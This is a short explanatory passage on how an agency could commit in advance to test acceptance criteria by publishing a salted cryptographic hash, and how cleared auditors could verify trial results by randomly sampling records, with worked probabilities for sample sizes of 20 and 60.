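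An agency could commit to its acceptance criteria before a test without making them public. It would publish a cryptographic hash of the file containing them, a short code that would change if anyone edited the file. Adding a long random number to the file first would keep outsiders from working out the contents by guessing. An auditor with a security clearance could later check the file against the code to confirm that nobody had loosened the criteria after seeing the results, though the code wouldn't show whether the criteria were strict enough.

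Cleared auditors, such as GAO's, can check the results themselves. Reading the agency's summary isn't enough, because the agency chose what to put in it. An auditor should pick trial records at random and compare each one with the original video and the aid's logged output. If 5 percent of the records are wrong, a sample of 20 has a 64 percent chance of including at least one wrong record, and a sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance.
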